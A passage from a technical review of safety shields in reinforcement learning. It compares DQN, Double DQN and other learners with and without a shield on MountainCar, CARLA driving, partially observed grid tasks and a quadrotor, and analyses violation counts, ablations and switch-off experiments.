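The clearest numbers come from Hashimoto and colleagues' version of MountainCar, a small control problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out. The standard program resets or stops the car at its limits, but they switched this off so the car could leave a prescribed range of positions and speeds. They counted every step outside that range as unsafe. Their shield, which they estimated from data while the agent trained, replaced any action that failed its test.

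The experiments tested the shield on a DQN and on SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next rather than the highest-valued one. The SARSA agent computed its values with a linear formula instead of a neural network. Each learner trained with 30 random seeds, with the shield on and off. A run counted as fully safe only if none of its 4,000 training steps was unsafe.

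| Learner | Fully safe runs, shield off | Fully safe runs, shield on | Runs that reached the goal, shield off | Runs that reached the goal, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

With either learner, the shield raised the number of fully safe runs from 9 to 30 out of 30. This is strong evidence that the shield caused the improvement, because nothing else changed between the two conditions and the effect is too large to be chance. The experimenters judged safety by comparing the car's real state with a range they had fixed beforehand, so the count does not depend on the shield's own test. Even with 30 safe runs out of 30, the failure rate in future runs could be as high as about 10 per cent.

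The goal-reaching results are weak evidence that the shield affects either agent. If it had no effect, a difference as large as the DQN's, 23 against 28, would occur about 15 per cent of the time, and one as large as SARSA's would occur 57 per cent of the time. The interaction, or the difference between the DQN's gain and SARSA's loss, is 27 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −2 to 55 if the four groups are independent. The shield may help a DQN reach the goal more than it helps SARSA, but 30 seeds per condition are not quite enough to establish this.

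Hashimoto and colleagues attribute SARSA's lower figure to the task, in which the car needs high speed to leave the valley but the shield restricts its actions near the edge of the safe range. This is plausible, but the same restriction applied to the DQN, which reached the goal more often. The two learners also differed in their exploration schedules and in how often the shield was updated, so the experiment does not isolate which feature of the DQN mattered. A run counted as successful if the car reached the goal once, which is a poor measure of how good the final policy was.

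### DQN and Double DQN behind the same shield

Carr and colleagues come closest to a full comparison of DQN variants with and without a safety layer. They trained five learners: DQN, Double DQN, PPO, a discrete-action version of SAC, and REINFORCE, an early algorithm that adjusts a policy directly according to the return of whole episodes. Each learner ran with and without the shield, and with and without a state estimator, which gives the agent the set of states it might currently be in. Across six tasks, this makes 120 combinations.

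In all six tasks the agent lacks some of the information it needs. In Obstacle, it crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. It can only tell whether it is on a trap or at the exit. In Refuel, a rover with a noisy battery gauge has to reach the far corner of a grid without running out of power. The tasks have between 37 and 5,976 states, and the program computed each shield in under three minutes.

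The target rule was the only listed difference between DQN and Double DQN, which is the right design for isolating the effect of Double Q-learning. Both agents struggled to find the best policy, even with the shield. Carr and colleagues suggest that the agents may not have had enough data to make use of the state estimates.

The settings may also explain the poor results. The Q-network had one hidden layer of 100 units, and its activation function is listed as "None". Without an activation function, a network with any number of layers can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot represent how one input changes the effect of another. The networks for PPO and REINFORCE did have activation functions. If the list is accurate, the poor results are weak evidence of how an ordinary DQN or Double DQN would learn behind a shield. Carr and colleagues mostly used a software library's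 default settings and note that tuning every agent was outside the scope of their work.

The comparison also has no separate safety figures for DQN and Double DQN. Carr and colleagues counted violations for REINFORCE, but present the results for these two variants as reward curves. Each point averages ten test episodes. In tasks where success earns 1,000 and failure earns -1,000, one extra failure lowers the average by about 200, so a modest difference between the variants would be hard to see. With the shield, both would have zero violations anyway, because the shield matched the environment. The study can show that the shield works with several learners, but not whether Double DQN is safer than DQN.

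### Information without a shield

With the state estimator, the information control mentioned earlier, unshielded agents still made unsafe choices. In the Obstacle maze, for example, one DQN reached a point where it could have been in either of two columns. Its estimated values were roughly 784 for moving south, 733 for west, 687 for east and 606 for north. It moved south twice and hit a trap.

When the possible positions narrowed to the dangerous column, the value of moving south was −456, so the network had learned that the move was bad there. It still accepted the risk while it was unsure of its position. Carr and colleagues read this as a sign that the DQN handled uncertainty poorly. The choice could also be a reasonable gamble for an agent that maximises average reward, if the dangerous column was unlikely enough. The shield prevents the gamble either way, because it blocks any move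 that could lead to a trap from any position the agent might be in.

A stricter version of this control gave an unshielded agent the observations, the list of possible states and the shield's mask as inputs. On the Obstacle task, this agent still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observations. An agent that only sees the mask has to learn by trial and error that the masked actions are bad, while a shielded agent cannot take them.

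The estimator did improve returns. On the same task, shielded REINFORCE needed about 2,000 episodes to learn a good policy without the estimator and far fewer with it. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy on all six tasks, even without a shield. Much of the shield's benefit to the return in these experiments may therefore come from making up for missing information. The gain should be smaller for an agent that already observes everything relevant.

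The size of the benefit also depended on the task. In Evade, where the agent must escape a faster robot, the shield barely changed the average reward because it often blocked nothing, and the actions it did block would rarely have led to a collision. In Refuel, the shield lowered the reward when episodes were very short. The shield made the rover go back to recharge before it could get stranded, while an unshielded rover could take the risk and often reach the goal in fewer than 13 steps. With longer episodes, the shielded rover had time for several attempts, so this disadvantage disappeared.

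### The same network with the layer on and off

Experiments with a single network can measure the layer's effect on that network. The earliest DQN examples are the *Seaquest* and simulated-car experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues. Only the shield changed in each experiment, so differences in the results can be attributed to it. But each experiment used one kind of network, so they don't show whether a better network would have reduced the crashes without a shield.

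*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zoon, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, does the same for a Double DQN in the driving simulator CARLA. It tests two shields. The first predicts the state that an action will lead to and checks whether that state is safe. The second uses a cautious driving policy that already works, and requires the agent's action to fall within a range around the action that policy would take. The width of the range depends on how safe the current state is.

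The second shield is useful when a designer has a safe controller but no reliable way to predict what will happen next. But the agent can depart from the initial policy only as far as the range allows. If that policy never overtakes, a narrow range may prevent the agent from learning to overtake.

With either shield, the Double DQN had no collisions during or after training, and it drove at least as efficiently as the unshielded version. Since the network was the same, the shields explain the difference in collisions. The two shields were quite different, which suggests that the result does not depend on the details of one design. However, Zoon tested them only in two simple scenarios, learning to drive straight on an empty lane and avoiding vehicles ahead on a straight road. These tests provide no evidence about lane changes, where braking is not always the safe choice and a shield has to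 consider several vehicles at once.

None of these experiments can show that Double DQN contributed to safety, because none also tested the same shields with a plain DQN.

### Different networks without a layer

Nasir and colleagues compared Double DQN with Dueling DQN on a lunar-landing task without a safety layer, using five seeds for each condition. Some agents learned from scratch, while others started with two hidden layers from a network that had learned to balance a pole. These hidden layers were frozen for the first 100 of 500 training episodes and trainable after that.

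| Agent | Mean episode reward from scratch | Mean episode reward after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 171 ± 38 | 212 ± 17 |
| Dueling DQN | 63 ± 149 | −145 ± 19 |

All five transferred Double agents had higher validation rewards than all five transferred Dueling agents. With five seeds on each side, such a complete separation would occur by chance in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The paper gives different validation rewards in two sections, but the Dueling agents are more than 300 points behind in both, so the ranking is more reliable than the individual values.

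The gap grew from 108 points when the agents learned from scratch to 357 points after transfer, though the Dueling results from scratch varied so widely that the smaller gap could be due to chance. This change is the most relevant result for a designer choosing a network to use with a safety layer, because it suggests that a network's effect in one setting is a poor guide to its effect in another. A safety layer also changes the setting by removing actions and altering which states the agent visits, so the network that performs better without a layer may not perform better with one.

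The study provides no direct evidence about safety because it included no safety layer and measured rewards and training loss, not crashes or unsafe proposals. Poor landings lower the reward, but so do slow or inefficient ones. The study also had no plain DQN for comparison, so the difference in reward does not show whether Double DQN improved results, Dueling DQN worsened them, or both.

### Removing one component

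The ablation by Kwon and colleagues is valuable because it comes close to testing all four combinations of using or omitting a safety layer and an extra training task. The extra task shapes the network's internal representation by making it predict the next state, reward and cost. The agent is not a DQN. It keeps its weights fixed once in use and adapts to a new task by reading the record of its earlier episodes. In the test, it moves around a grid, sees only its own position, and has to work out from rewards and costs where the goal and the hazards are.

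The layer lowers the probability of an action whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, rather than blocking it. An action predicted to exceed the budget by 2 units keeps about 14 per cent of its original weight ($e^{-2} \approx 0.14$).

| Condition | Average cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.66 | 0.625 |
| Layer only | 1.75 | 0.770 |
| Representation training only | 2.00 | 0.808 |
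| Both | 0.92 | 0.898 |

The first row is SCARED, the existing method that Kwon and colleagues extended. With both components added, the cost was 1.66, far below the earlier estimates of 2.8 and 3.8, so the two effects neither add nor multiply. Neither component alone reduced the cost. The layer lowered the cost by 1.08 with the representation training but raised it by 0.09 without that training. The interaction is therefore 1.17, larger than the total improvement of 0.74.

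In this system, the layer's contribution to safety cannot be separated from the network's. The layer relies on a learned cost estimate, so it can work only if that estimate is good, and the representation training improved it. A shield computed from a separate model does not depend on the learner's network, so its effect can be similar for very different learners, as in the MountainCar experiment.

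The returns help explain why the single components did not lower the cost. Each made the agent much better at reaching the goal, and an agent that moves around more to find a goal can also run into more hazards. Without the representation training, the layer lowered the cost only when it also sharply reduced the return. When Kwon and colleagues made the layer ten times stronger, the cost fell to 0.95, almost as low as with the full method, but the return fell to 0.218, compared with 0.898 for the full method.

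Two weaknesses limit the precision of these figures. SCARED is a separate baseline that may differ from the full system in more than the two missing parts, and any other differences may affect the first row. The standard errors, which are at most 0.07 for cost, measure variation across test episodes but not across training runs. The interaction of 1.17 is large enough that it is probably real, but its exact size could change if the agents were retrained.

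### Removing the layer after training

Carr and colleagues' switch-off experiments provide evidence on whether agents learn caution from a shield. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield was active fell from 1 to 0. The table gives their violation counts for REINFORCE across 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
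|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the learning curves, training switched abruptly from shielded to unshielded after 1,000 episodes. If the counts in the table follow the same schedule, all 1,867 violations occurred in the remaining 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47 per cent. The unshielded agent's rate was 63 per cent over the whole of training. The agent therefore learned very little about avoiding violations during its shielded episodes, although it did learn how to reach the goals.

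After training, the agent whose shield was removed abruptly committed about half as many violations as the agent that never had one. The difference may come partly from its early shielded training, which let it find the rewards before it had to deal with the dangers, and partly from the thousands of unshielded episodes that followed.

The gradual version had 5 violations instead of 1,023. As the shield fades, the agent occasionally experiences the result of an unsafe action, while most of its episodes still go well. However, it had only 27 failures to learn from during training. It may have learned good routes that rarely came near danger, or the shield may have stayed active long enough to prevent most failures. The fixed-weight test described earlier would help distinguish these explanations.

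Carr and colleagues conclude that agents trained with a shield can remain safe without it, so a designer can eventually switch off a shield that is too cautious. Their counts support this only when the shield is switched off gradually, and a few violations occurred even then. They recommend the approach for cases where a violation is unfortunate but not critical. They also plotted rewards for a DQN under both switch-off methods, but a small number of violations may not be visible in a reward curve, so the evidence that a DQN learns to avoid violations is weaker than for REINFORCE.

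### When the reward conflicts with the constraint

Yun and colleagues reported the most extreme result, in which their quadrotor was never safe once they removed its safety layer. This was largely because of the task's design. The target path was a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres, centred 2 metres above the ground, so it rose to 3.5 metres, but the quadrotor had to stay below a 3-metre ceiling. The reward therefore encouraged the agent to fly through the ceiling, and only the layer prevented it.

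The agent also started from a network already trained to follow the loop without any safety constraint. During training with the layer, it could keep proposing the forbidden part of the loop because the reward did not penalise proposals that the layer corrected.

Other agents in the same experiment trained without a layer but received a penalty for every violation. They used the same algorithm, SAC, and started from the same kind of pretrained network. With a penalty of 1, they were safe in 47.3 per cent of episodes, and with a penalty of 1,000, in 99.9 per cent. On this task, training with a large penalty made the network far more cautious than training with the layer did. It also made the agent less accurate, with a typical position error of 1.14 metres, compared with 0.59 metres for the agent that trained and flew with the layer.

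Adding the layer only after training also kept every episode safe, so training with it improved tracking but not safety. An engineer who expects to remove the layer later would need to train the network with the penalty or some other signal that identifies unsafe proposals.

Zoon tested two such signals with the Double DQN. One trains the agent on fabricated experiences, which can supply examples of unsafe actions that the shield keeps out of the replay buffer. The other changes the loss function. Both taught the agent to stop proposing actions that the shield would overrule, so a DQN variant can learn to anticipate a shield if its training includes a reason to do so. The agent may still be unsafe without the shield, even if it makes very few unsafe proposals with it on, because it may reach unfamiliar states once the shield is off.

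Overall, the evidence suggests that blocking unsafe actions does not by itself reliably teach agents to avoid them. Agents were often unsafe after their safety layer was removed, unless they had also been exposed to failures or penalties during training. The variation that Hamilton and colleagues found between random seeds also supports this conclusion.

### The comparison that is missing

None of the studies discussed here compares violations across plain, Double, Dueling and distributional DQNs, each with the same safety layer on and off. That comparison would be the most direct evidence for DQN variants. The next table shows what the closest studies cover, including the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues described earlier.

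| Study | DQN variants | Layer on and off | Separate safety results for each variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Plain | Yes | Only one variant |
| Krasowski and colleagues | Plain | Yes | Only one variant |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Plain | Yes | Only one variant |
| Zoon | Double | Yes | Only one variant |
| Carr and colleagues | Plain and Double | Yes | No, reward curves |
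| Nasir and colleagues | Double and Dueling | No layer | No safety measure |

Comparing results from different studies does not show which network is safer. The shielded DQN on MountainCar and the shielded Double DQN in CARLA both had no violations, but their tasks involved different dangers and they used different shields.

The experiment could mostly reuse existing methods. The shields of Carr and colleagues take at most a few minutes to compute, and their masks can be applied to any network that outputs a value for each action. Adding a Dueling and a distributional network to their plain and Double DQNs would give eight conditions per task. The Q-networks would first need activation functions and some tuning so that all of them could learn the tasks. Because of the floor effect, comparing the shielded networks would require using returns and unsafe proposals.
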